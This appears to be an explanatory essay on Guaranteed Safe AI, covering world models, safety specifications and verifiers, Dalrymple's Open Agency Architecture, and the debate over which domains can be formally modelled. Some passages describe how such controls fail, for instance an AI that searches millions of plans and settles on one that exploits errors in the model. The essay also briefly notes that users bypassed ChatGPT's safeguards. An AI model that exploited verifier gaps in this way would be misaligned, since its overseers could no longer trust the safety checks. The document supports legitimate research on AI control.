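# Which real-world domains can be formally modelled and given checkable safety specifications

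## The proposal and the question of where it applies

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems using mathematical proof. It builds on formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove theorems about what a program or circuit can do. Engineers have verified parts of aircraft and railway systems this way, as well as at least one operating-system kernel. Advocates of GS AI want to extend such proofs from the program to its effects on the world. An AI's output would take effect only after a separate check had shown that it leads to acceptable results.

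Developers of today's leading AI systems rely mostly on testing. They look for bad behaviour, correct what they find, and release the system when the results seem good enough. Tests can reveal a fault but cannot show that none remains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months and whose safety measures users bypassed within a day of its release. Hardly anyone objects to replacing tests with proofs where proofs are available, but people disagree about whether they are available only for software and machines or also for markets, politics, conversation and scientific research, where the outcome depends on people and on mechanisms that nobody has yet described.

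### Three components and a bathtub

Suppose an AI system controls a bathtub's tap and has to fill the tub without flooding the floor. The *world model* is a mathematical description of what can happen after each possible output of the AI. In this example, the tub starts empty, the plug holds, and the open tap delivers between 8 and 12 litres a minute. The *safety specification* states precisely, in the world model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the tub must never hold more than 180 litres. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks, relative to the world model, that the specification holds, or that the probability of its failing is no higher than a stated limit.

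If the AI proposes opening the tap for 14 minutes, the verifier multiplies 14 by the highest flow in the model, gets 168 litres and accepts the plan. It rejects a plan of 16 minutes because that could bring in 192 litres. If the real tap runs at a steady 10 litres a minute, 16 minutes would produce only 160 litres, so the verifier has rejected a safe plan. This can happen because the model is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real tap can do and possibly more.

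The proof for the 14-minute plan shows that the tub holds at most 168 litres in every course of events that the model allows. It does not apply if the model is wrong, for example because a new tap delivers 15 litres a minute or somebody left the tub half full. The specification can also be wrong. The 180-litre limit allows a bath at 70 degrees, and it does not account for water that may spill over the rim when a person climbs in. Rereading the proof would not uncover any of these problems, because the proof has no mistake in it.

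Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each of *n* time steps, a plan proved safe over those steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 99% over ten steps and about 37% over a thousand. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the tap, because no proof supplies it.

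A verifier without a world model can still check how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs, for instance that the AI never issues a command to run the tap for longer than 15 minutes. Whether the floor stays dry also depends on the bathroom, so proving anything about that requires a model of the bathroom.

### The Open Agency Architecture and its hypotheses

The most ambitious version of the idea needs a model of something close to the whole world. David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) set it out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He wanted an AI system that could help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which a badly built AI could cause a global catastrophe, without causing one itself. The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) separates three activities that a single neural network could otherwise perform all at once: learning about the world and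 what people want, planning, and acting. His precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that plans inside a model of its game.

Kolly and Segerie explained the plan for a wider audience in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread. Language models of nearly human ability would write the world model piece by piece from existing science, while people checked it line by line. Other language models would help people express their wishes in the model's vocabulary and look for situations that satisfy every written wish but still leave people unhappy. A planning AI would train inside the model. A model checker, a program that proves bounds on how a system can behave, would then test the resulting policy against the wishes, and a formal bargaining procedure would choose among the policies on behalf of the stakeholders. Once deployed, the chosen policy would run for perhaps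 a week and assign tasks to narrow agents that run for perhaps a minute. Kolly and Segerie describe the world model as a cross between Google Earth and two video games, and rank building it among the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Dalrymple thought building it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

The proposal depends on several hypotheses. The *scientific sufficiency hypothesis* holds that it is feasible to build a model that captures the critical dynamics accurately enough for the purpose, and that a group of humans understands as fully as they understand existing science. Dalrymple wanted the model to be "infra-Bayesian", which in his usage means that it contains a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian model contains one, so that modellers need not invent probabilities they do not have. Kolly and Segerie say the set must be wide enough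 that reality is not too far from it, but still computationally tractable. They think the model can leave out advanced physics and start at quantum chemistry, since a verified system would avoid risky physics experiments. Even so, simulating a single room molecule by molecule would take too much computation, so the model would have to include chemistry when a robot in the room is running a chemical experiment and leave it out otherwise. Kolly and Segerie do not know how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

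According to the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, a few formal constraints are enough to avoid catastrophe, without a full account of human values. ("Deontic" refers to what is permitted and forbidden.) In Dalrymple's formulation, people can find a set of understandable features of the possible futures in the model such that humanity very probably survives if they all stay near zero, and keeping them there is achievable. He gives the example that a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident their ears are safe as long as the sound stays below 80 decibels. Kolly and Segerie report that he expected such constraints to hold for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution, and they worry about relying on them for decades. The worry is fair, because Dalrymple writes in his post that the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for "some number of decades".

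The *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that the proofs themselves can be found efficiently enough to make the whole approach worth adopting. Dalrymple proposes letting capable AI guide the search for a proof in a way that bad guidance can slow the search but never make a false proof pass. Kolly and Segerie were hopeful because neural network verification had progressed from networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, although methods for checking trained agents still worked only in simple environments. Dalrymple also hypothesises that designers can train an agent to perform well within a fixed period without locking in its effects afterwards.

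Model-checking feasibility is a claim about computation. Given a model and a specification, the difficulty of checking depends on their size and structure, whatever they describe. Scientific sufficiency and deontic sufficiency depend on the domain. Whether a good enough model exists depends on what the AI's actions will affect, and whether a few constraints suffice depends on whether harm in that domain can be measured, as noise can with a decibel meter. Kolly and Segerie mention two ways in which the finished system might end the risk period, "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot". The modellers would need a great deal of chemistry and biology for the nanobots. They would need a model of how people change their minds for the chatbot, and some measure of when persuasion becomes harmful.

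Dalrymple argued that if any hypothesis failed, it would fail visibly before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is convincing for model checking, since a missing proof is easy to notice, but less so for scientific sufficiency. Kolly and Segerie concede that infra-Bayesian methods do not deal with unknown unknowns, facts no modeller has thought of, and a plan that exploits such a fact could pass the check.

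Dalrymple stopped using OAA as a proper name in 2024. By then he had moved the work into a British government research programme, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, which Nora Ammann now directs.

### The 2024 definition

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a related proposal, which is to build AI that provably meets requirements written by humans. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro describe GS AI as the broader family that includes this and similar proposals. The founding GS AI paper has seventeen authors, including Dalrymple, Tegmark and Omohundro.

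Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier. They also require the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the verifier to provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee may be a formal proof, a bound on a probability or, more weakly, an estimate that is certain to become correct only as computing time grows without limit. The most demanding condition is that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should over-approximate them where feasible.

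Under the proposal, a world model need not be complete, and the right level of detail varies with the specification and the context of use. A model for the 180-litre rule can ignore everything except water. If the rule were instead that nobody in the house comes to harm, the relevant effects would include the temperature of the water, the slippery floor, the hair dryer on the shelf and the children's habits, even though the AI still only turns a tap. The size of the model therefore depends as much on the specification as on what the AI can do.

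The paper then ranks ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

- **Level 0:** no explicit model; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design.
- **Level 1:** a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- **Level 2:** a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models of what influences what, and how likely each effect is), which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models made by humans.
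- **Level 3:** one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that human experts in the domain have audited in full.
- **Level 4:** models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- **Level 5:** no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Level 0 has no model because the developer has not written down their assumptions, and Level 5 has none because the proof needs no assumptions. The limit on the length of a tap command is a Level 5 property, since it holds whatever the plumbing does. The ranking does not cover how hard each level is to reach in a given domain, but the authors expect engineers to write adequate models by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, as with aircraft controllers. For AI systems that deal directly with human users, the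 world economy or sensitive ecosystems, they concede that handwritten models may not be accurate enough and that machine learning would have to fill the gap. They also allow one system to mix levels, with rigorous models of its own sensors and weaker ones of its social surroundings.

World models with formal guarantees have since entered mainstream research agendas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes them among its priorities but notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

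### The disputants

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that no one will soon obtain strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He holds that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so engineers can at best get guarantees about a rough approximation of reality over a short period. He also thinks that most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern, such as dangerous DNA and misinformation, are too hard to model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with roughly a million users, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verification tools cannot handle the weights of even a small language model. He adds that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality. Both men still support narrower uses of formal verification. Dickson wants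 more of it for the code inside critical systems, and Hatfield-Dodds wants it as one method among several, without the larger claims made for it.

Proponents differ on how widely the approach applies. Omohundro claims the most. He and Tegmark called provable safety the only path to guaranteed safe control of AI with general, human-level abilities, and said it would soon be technically feasible. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, he also suggested that hardware with provable properties could enforce contracts between people and so resolve many social dilemmas. Dalrymple had once objected that the map is not the territory, but by 2022 he thought good enough maps were plausible, though they would probably have to represent Knightian uncertainty, the kind to which no one can responsibly assign a single probability. Ammann sets much narrower limits. In her 2025 reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds,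 *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she says the approach suits domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She rules out chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and she does not promise "100% safety". She hopes that many narrow applications will add up to wide coverage. The programme thesis she published in 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, also lists epidemiology and macroeconomics, but says that verifiers in such fields may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

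## What a world model has to get right

The bathtub model gives the tap's flow as a range of 8 to 12 litres a minute, and the proof about the 14-minute plan carries over to a real bathroom if the real flow is within that range. A range of 9.5 to 9.9 would describe a tap that delivers exactly 10 much more closely, but it would be dangerous because it excludes the real flow. If the tub's limit were 139 litres, the verifier would multiply 14 by 9.9, get 138.6 and accept the plan, but the real tub would take in 140.

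### Soundness and precision

Besides being *sound*, a world model can be *precise*, meaning that it allows little beyond what the real system can do. The range of 8 to 12 litres is sound but rather imprecise, while 9.5 to 9.9 is precise but unsound. A safety guarantee needs soundness first. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates this with a model that implies some temperature stays below 50. That can be true even though the model leaves the exact temperature open.

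An imprecise model can make the verifier reject safe plans, as it did with the harmless 16-minute plan. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry for controllers. A controller that meets the specification in a sound model also meets it in reality, but if engineers find no such controller, they have learned little, because one may still exist for the real system.

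Good predictions do not make a model sound either. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to simulate, and a learned approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most humans. Nobody has a certified bound on the approximation's error, so the simulation could not support a proof about where the ball will land.

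Dalrymple and colleagues express soundness as a condition on two ways of taking a step. Let *X* be the set of states of the real system and *f* its dynamics, which give the probabilities of the next state from each state. Let *A* be the smaller set of states in the model, with dynamics *g*. A relation *a* links the two by assigning to each real state the model states that describe it. The model is a sound abstraction when

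*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*

Here ∘ means "followed by", read left to right, and ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows whatever the left-hand side can produce. On the left, the real system takes a step, and an observer then looks up the description of the resulting state. On the right, the observer looks up the description of the starting state, and the model then takes a step from that description.

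Suppose the tub holds 100.4 litres and the model records only whole-litre bands. The real tap adds 10.3 litres in a minute, bringing the tub to 110.7, in the band from 110 to 111. In the model, the tub starts in the band from 100 to 101, gains between 8 and 12 litres, and ends anywhere from 108 to 113. The real result is within that range, so the condition holds for this state. With a new tap that delivers 15 litres a minute, the tub would reach 115.4, outside that range, and the condition would fail.

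The condition has to hold for every state that can arise. Modellers then need to check only single steps, because each step starts from a correct description, which makes the whole chain correct. But the descriptions become less precise as the chain gets longer. In the model, a tub that starts empty holds between 8 and 12 litres after one minute and between 112 and 168 after fourteen, so the range widens from 4 litres to 56.

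### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

A probabilistic model gives each possible outcome a probability, while a nondeterministic model only lists the possible outcomes. In computer science, "nondeterministic" does not mean "random". The bathtub model is nondeterministic because it includes flows of 8.5 and 10 litres as possible outcomes but gives neither a probability.

When a modeller knows only the range of the flow, assuming even odds and independence can make the case that matters look almost impossible. Suppose she assumes that in each minute the flow is equally likely to take any value between 8 and 12 litres, independently of the other minutes. High and low minutes then mostly cancel out, and the chance that 14 minutes bring in more than 160 litres is about one in five million. But if the mains pressure is high, the tap may run at 12 litres a minute the whole time and deliver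 168.

Many situations call for a mixture, in which the modeller knows something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. The model can then contain a set of probability distributions, which statisticians call a *credal set*. In their formal definition, Dalrymple and colleagues make a world model a function

*m* : *S* × *Act* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*))

which takes a state of the world and an action of the AI and returns a set (𝒫) of probability distributions (Δ) over what the AI observes next and which state follows. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. If it contains every distribution over a list of outcomes, the model is purely nondeterministic. The authors want this machinery above all for people, since they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. A modeller can instead list a set of possible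 behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them.

A guarantee over a set is a statement about its worst member. If *M* is the set and δ the highest acceptable probability of harm, the verifier must show that

max over *P* in *M* of *P*(harm) ≤ δ

*M* needs to include the true model, but nobody ever needs to find out which member that is.

The best-developed tools for such calculations come from work on *Markov decision processes*, models in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys versions in which these probabilities are uncertain. Researchers treat the problem as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary opponent, called "nature", picks the permitted probabilities that are worst for the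 agent. In an *interval* model, each probability has a lower and an upper limit, which makes nature's best move easy to find. Nature gives every possible next state its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper limits.

The calculation becomes much harder if probabilities in different states depend on one another, for instance because one cold spell raises demand in every town at once. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy is then NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on all large models. A modeller can ignore this dependence and return to separate intervals. This only adds possibilities, so the model remains sound, but the calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) is part of research that tries to recover some of the lost precision with sets that are tighter than plain intervals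 but still manageable.

Dalrymple had infra-Bayesian models in mind for the Open Agency Architecture. In these models, an agent judges a plan by its worst expected result over a set of probability distributions and revises the set as observations come in. The designers of infra-Bayesianism wanted a theory for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly true.

### A medicine store

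Suppose an AI system manages the stock of a medicine and proposes how large a reserve to hold for the next 30 days. Regular deliveries cover normal demand, but on some days demand spikes. Each spike uses up one unit of the reserve, and nobody can refill it until the 30 days are over. The safety specification requires that the chance of running out be at most 2%. In the world model, the chance of a spike on any day is at most 3%, whatever happened on earlier days.

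This is an interval model, and it assumes less than it may seem to. The chance of a spike can differ from day to day, and it can depend on the weather or on last week's sales, so long as it never exceeds 3%. The modeller does not assume that the days are independent. Let *V*ₖ(*r*) be the highest probability of running out with *k* days to go and *r* units in reserve. It equals 1 if the store has already run out, and 0 if no days remain and it has not. Otherwise

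*V*ₖ(*r*) = max over *p* from 0 to 0.03 of [ *p* · *V*ₖ₋₁(*r* − 1) + (1 − *p*) · *V*ₖ₋₁(*r*) ]

A smaller reserve never lowers the risk, so the worst case is *p* = 0.03 every day. Without any reserve, the worst-case chance of running out is 3% with one day to go, 5.91% with two and 59.9% over 30 days. The 30-day risk falls to 22.7% if the reserve covers one spike, 6.0% if it covers two and 1.2% if it covers three, so the verifier accepts a reserve of three units or more. Suilen and colleagues explain that the worst case for interval models like this one is the same whether the unknown chance is fixed or can change at each step, so fixing it for the whole month would not change the result.

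If a spike can set off panic buying, another spike may be nearly certain the next day. The limit of 3% "whatever came before" is then false, and so is the guarantee of 1.2%. The modeller can make the model sound again by keeping the 3% limit until the first spike and setting no limit afterwards. With three units in reserve, the store then runs out in the worst case whenever the first spike comes by day 27, and the probability of that can be as high as 1 − 0.97²⁷, or 56.1%.

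A rumour could start a panic on any morning, even without a spike first. If nobody can name a limit that would hold on such a morning, the only sound interval for each day runs from 0 to 1, and the set then includes a month in which demand spikes every day.

| Reserve covers | At most 3% on every day | No limit after the first spike | No limit on any day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 spikes | 59.9% | 59.9% | 100% |
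| 1 spike | 22.7% | 58.7% | 100% |
| 2 spikes | 6.0% | 57.4% | 100% |
| 3 spikes | 1.2% | 56.1% | 100% |

The last column contains *vacuous bounds*, since the probability of running out is at most 1 for any store. The bound is not always this weak. If someone can defend a daily limit of 5% that also covers panic, three units bring the worst case down to 6.1%. With a limit of 10%, they bring it to 35.3%. The store can also avoid relying on probabilities by holding 30 units, which covers a spike every day. Or it can sell one box per customer, which keeps the mathematics the same but changes how the shop operates so that a low limit becomes believable.

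By this reasoning, a domain has a useful world model if a set wide enough to contain reality is still narrow enough to exclude harm for at least one plan worth carrying out. Widening the set makes it more likely to contain reality but harder to exclude harm. The bathtub passes this test easily because the width of the pipe limits the flow. The medicine store passes if panic has a limit and fails otherwise.

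The number of parts in a system often matters less than whether they act independently. If ten thousand customers each buy a box with a probability of 10%, independently of one another, sales will be close to 1,000, give or take a few dozen, and the modeller doesn't need to know anything about any single customer. If they all react to the same rumour, sales can be anything from 0 to 10,000. Ammann similarly excludes problems that depend on individual people in ways that the law of large numbers cannot average out.

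### Objections and replies

Ammann accepts Dickson's premise that proofs never concern the world itself, but replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a sound over-approximation is enough for substantive claims about safety. This reduces what a modeller has to establish. A plumber who cannot predict the flow at 8 p.m. may still be quite sure that the pipe cannot carry more than 12 litres a minute. But that limit is still a claim about a physical pipe, which proof cannot establish. In the store, one such claim was false although every calculation was correct.

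A related objection concerns *initial conditions*, the state from which a prediction starts. Dickson doubts that anyone could measure them in enough detail, for example in a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. They propose to infer such facts from data and to treat the remaining uncertainty conservatively. Ammann adds that only a deterministic model needs complete initial conditions, since a model that allows ranges of values can start from a range.

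Her answer works for the tub. If somebody may have left up to 10 litres in it, the 14-minute plan leaves at most 178 litres in the tub and still passes. The answer works less well in systems where small differences grow. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles every minute, it reaches about a metre after ten minutes and a kilometre after twenty, so a sound model soon has to allow almost any outcome. Better measurement does not help much, because halving the initial uncertainty delays the growth by only one minute.

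In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone must still vouch for the model, so he would rather developers did threat modelling directly, asking which harms they fear and why those harms would or would not occur.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world may be too complex to model by pointing out that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. A world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. Testing relies on such beliefs too. For example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its makers may conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles, but that conclusion no longer holds if other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars.

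The reply is correct, but it shows only that GS AI's rivals also make assumptions. Methods differ in how many assumptions they need and how strong those are. A limit on the length of a tap command needs no assumptions about the plumbing, and threat modelling can work from a list of hazards without putting an upper limit on the probability of each. The better argument for a written model is that other people can criticise it. An epidemiologist who reads "at most 0.03, whatever came before" will immediately ask about panic buying, whereas nobody may ever notice the same assumption inside a training set. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly answer that good threat modelling would have led to the same question with much less work.

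Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that adequate models should be possible, because an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world that can be modelled, but this inference is weak.

A plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route. For example, a burglar needs to know about only one open window, but an owner who wants to prove the house secure needs to know about every window.

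Dietterich's objection is the hardest to answer. His 2017 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished "known unknowns", which a computer can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its models do not capture. He later commented that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need a perfect account of the system's own ignorance, which is impossible.

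A sound model needs only an outer limit on what its makers do not know, such as the pipe provides for the tub, so requiring a "perfect" model asks for too much. In a truly open domain, nobody can identify such a limit. To be sure of including the unknown unknowns, a modeller has to keep widening the set of possibilities until it excludes nothing. Dietterich is therefore right about domains without such limits, but wrong if he means that all physical settings lack them.

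Ammann lists this comment among the criticisms of safety specifications and replies that designers can specify conservatively which states a system may enter and keep a simpler backup controller ready to take over. The backup also needs assumptions, at least about what can happen while it is taking over. Dietterich (2025) concludes instead, in his slides on machine learning and safety engineering, that no single validation method is enough and that engineers should treat safety as a matter of continual control and redesign.

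### What evidence could show that a model is sound

For some models the evidence comes from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that quantum gravity, for example, makes no difference to present AI systems. If engineers derived a model from those theories, and the specification also required the system to stay within the domain where the theories hold, they could have great confidence in the result. This would take an enormous amount of computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stacking approximate models on top of one another, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

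Elsewhere the evidence has to come from observation, which supports an upper limit only under further assumptions. Suppose the medicine store has had no spike for 99 days. If every day has the same chance of a spike, independently of the others, the manager can be 95% confident that this chance is below 3%. However, the model's limit was meant to hold on any day, "whatever came before", and none of the 99 days came after a spike, so the records contain no information about panic buying. Even without panic buying, showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a million per day would take about three million spike-free days, or some 8,200 years.

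Control engineers have studied this problem closely, and the survey by Samari and colleagues sorts their guarantees by what they take for granted:

- **Random samples.** From independent samples of the system's behaviour, engineers can show, with a stated confidence, that a new sample will violate the requirement with at most a stated probability. The new sample has to come from the same source as the old ones.
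- **Limits on change.** If the engineers know how sharply the outcome can change when the starting point changes slightly (a *Lipschitz* bound), they can test a grid of points and cover the gaps between them. For a system without randomness the guarantee is then certain. The number of points grows exponentially, so that ten values for each variable mean a thousand tests for three variables and ten billion for ten.
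- **Known structure.** If the system has a suitable known form, a single sufficiently varied recording of its behaviour may be enough.

The first two methods need many separate runs from chosen or random starting points, which are slow, expensive and disruptive to collect from a real plant. Samari and colleagues therefore consider them suited mainly to simulators. But a guarantee learned from a simulator holds for the real plant only if the simulator models the plant accurately.

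*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) derives an interval model of an unknown system from noisy observations, with a stated confidence that the intervals hold throughout each region of the model. The method requires known Lipschitz bounds, and the components of the next state must be independent given the present state. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a procedure, also reliant on Lipschitz bounds, that can widen the model to include transitions that never appeared in the data. This errs on the side of safety but moves the model slightly closer to a vacuous bound.

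None of these assumptions is absurd for a motor or a chemical reactor, where engineers can often justify a limit on how fast things change. Such a limit is much harder to justify for a crowd of customers. Observations are more decisive when they contradict a model. If the tap delivers 13 litres in a single minute, the bathtub model is wrong, and a *runtime monitor*, which compares observations with the model during operation, can at least detect such a failure when it happens.

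A guarantee can still rest on evidence that falls short of certainty. If the model has at most probability ε of going wrong in any one step, the guarantee holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound falls to 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every model error as a disaster and many errors would do no harm.

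The formula is optimistic in another respect, because it needs ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has held so far*. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps might never occur in the same run, and we can conclude only that the model holds for all *n* steps with probability at least 1 − *n*ε. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.90 after 100 steps but zero after 1,000, so it no longer guarantees anything.

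Long runs also require a very small ε. To keep the probability at 99% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in 100,000, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take some 300,000 independent steps without an error. Those steps would also have to resemble the ones the AI is about to take. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and that one should assume in advance that conditions will shift. An AI that searches through millions of plans for the one that scores best in the model may also settle on a plan that scores well because the model is wrong about it. An error rate that engineers measured on ordinary plans would then be too low for that plan.

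## What makes a safety specification checkable

An unsafe plan can also pass because the specification is wrong, even when the world model is perfect. For example, the 180-litre rule allows a scalding bath.

A safety specification must meet four conditions. It must be *expressible*, meaning it refers only to things in the world model. A rule about temperature has no meaning in a model that tracks only volume. It must be *evaluable*, meaning a program can determine whether it holds in the courses of events the model allows. It must be *satisfiable*, meaning at least one worthwhile plan meets it completely. And it must be *sufficient*, meaning that when it holds, the harm people care about does not occur.

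Let φ stand for "the rule holds" and H for "harm occurs". A verifier can show that φ fails with probability at most δ in the model. To conclude that harm also has a probability of at most δ, one needs a further step:

φ ⇒ not H

A verifier can prove this step only if somebody has written H in the model's vocabulary, and in that case "not H" could itself be the specification. Otherwise, people have to judge the step for themselves. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the worry that they will judge it wrongly the "intent-specification gap".

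### Decibels and advice

Dalrymple's rule that hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels does well on all four conditions. A model of a room can include sound pressure, comparing a number with 80 is trivial, and a concert can stay under the limit. The rule is also sufficient, at least for hearing, because noise damages ears by a well-understood physical mechanism. It does not protect sleep, because 70 decibels of noise at night can wake people and is still within the limit.

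Dalrymple and colleagues contrast such cases with the requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. Aspirin helps one person with a headache but endangers another who takes blood thinners, so the model would need to include the user's medicines and what the user does next. Designers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, so two people who know every relevant fact may still disagree about whether somebody was harmed, and a more detailed model cannot settle that disagreement.

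A clear rule can still be hard to evaluate. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that safety is undecidable for general agents, meaning that no single program can give the right answer for all of them, and that it remains intractable when the agents have finite resources. It considers measuring instead how hard it is to construct an input that makes an agent issue a dangerous request. GS AI avoids part of this problem because its gatekeeper, the component that lets an output take effect only after the check has passed, examines one proposed output at a time and can refuse any it fails to check. The problem returns when the proposed output is a program that will act for months.

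The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues allows many kinds of rule, including limits on probabilities over time and statements about what would have happened otherwise. It excludes scores without an upper limit. "Produce as much medicine as possible" can never be fully satisfied, so an AI pursuing it always has a reason to produce more, while an AI that has to keep a room below 80 decibels has nothing more to gain once the noise is under that limit.

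### Eight levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications, like world models, by how much safety they would give if they succeeded:

- **Level 0:** no specification.
- **Level 1:** a pool of human judges evaluates the system.
- **Level 2:** people write the specification in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it.
- **Level 3:** people write formal rules by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
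- **Level 4:** the rule is a logical formula, but neural networks link some of its terms, such as "person", to physical states.
- **Level 5:** an AI assembles the specification from parts, and people audit all of them.
- **Level 6:** people write formal rules by hand for safety in a comprehensive sense.
- **Level 7:** the specification encodes everything people might want, in every context.

The decibel rule belongs at Level 3. Engineers already routinely write specifications at this level for robots and medical devices. Dalrymple and colleagues also see easy gains there, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

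At Level 4, almost any word can be evaluated, since a trained network will return a number for "harm" in any state, but whether the number is right depends on the training. Learning the whole rule from human choices is also difficult because many different reward functions usually fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited.

### Getting by without a theory of harm

Designers can often leave most of what counts as harm out of a safety specification. Ammann recommends specifying the task separately from the states that the system must not enter. This gives a *reach-avoid* problem, in which the system must reach a target without passing through a forbidden region. For the bath, the target might be 150 litres and the forbidden region everything above 180 litres or 40 degrees. A badly chosen target then makes the bath less comfortable but not unsafe, because safety depends only on the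 forbidden region. If a backup controller is available, designers need only prove that it could still bring the system back to safety. That is easier, but someone still has to specify which states are safe to return to.

Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the GS AI paper, and his colleagues recommend specifying the whole system instead of its parts. For example, the image-recognition software in a car has no complete specification, because nobody can write a formula for which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. But "the car does not hit anyone" refers only to positions and speeds, which a model of a road contains. To check it, the verifier still needs a limit on how badly the image recognition can err.

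Some rules compare a plan with doing nothing. Kolly and Segerie give the example of not increasing people's probability of dying. A hospital cannot satisfy the rule "no patient dies", but it can satisfy a comparative one. When the model contains a set *M* of probability distributions, the comparison has to take place inside each member of the set:

max over *P* in *M* of [ *P*(death | plan) − *P*(death | nothing) ] ≤ δ

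Suppose the severity of a flu season is unknown, so a patient's risk of dying without the plan could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, and the plan cuts that risk by a tenth in every case. Comparing the plan's worst case, 2.7%, with the best case without it, 1%, would make a helpful plan look harmful. The plan satisfies the formula because the formula compares risks for the same severity, 2.7% with 3% and 0.9% with 1%.

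When an AI proposes a single new treatment, "doing nothing" is a clear alternative to compare it with. If the AI has run the ventilators for a year, doing nothing may mean switching them off, which is more dangerous than almost any plan.

### Boundaries around persons

For the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple hoped to express most prohibitions as a duty not to cross certain boundaries, especially those of people. The mathematical tool is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once the values of these variables are known, information about the outside doesn't help predict the inside. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines an organism's boundary as an approximate, directed version of a Markov blanket.

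Let *V* be the state of a person's organs, *B* the state of the skin and senses, and *E* everything outside. One way to write an intact boundary is

*I*(*V*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *B*ₜ) ≈ 0

The left-hand side measures how much information the surroundings add about the state of the organs a moment later, for an observer who already knows the current state of the organs and skin. It is normally small. A bullet makes it large because the state of the organs then depends on where the bullet was, and a virus that enters the body does the same more slowly. A specification that kept this quantity near zero would therefore forbid violence and releasing a pandemic pathogen.

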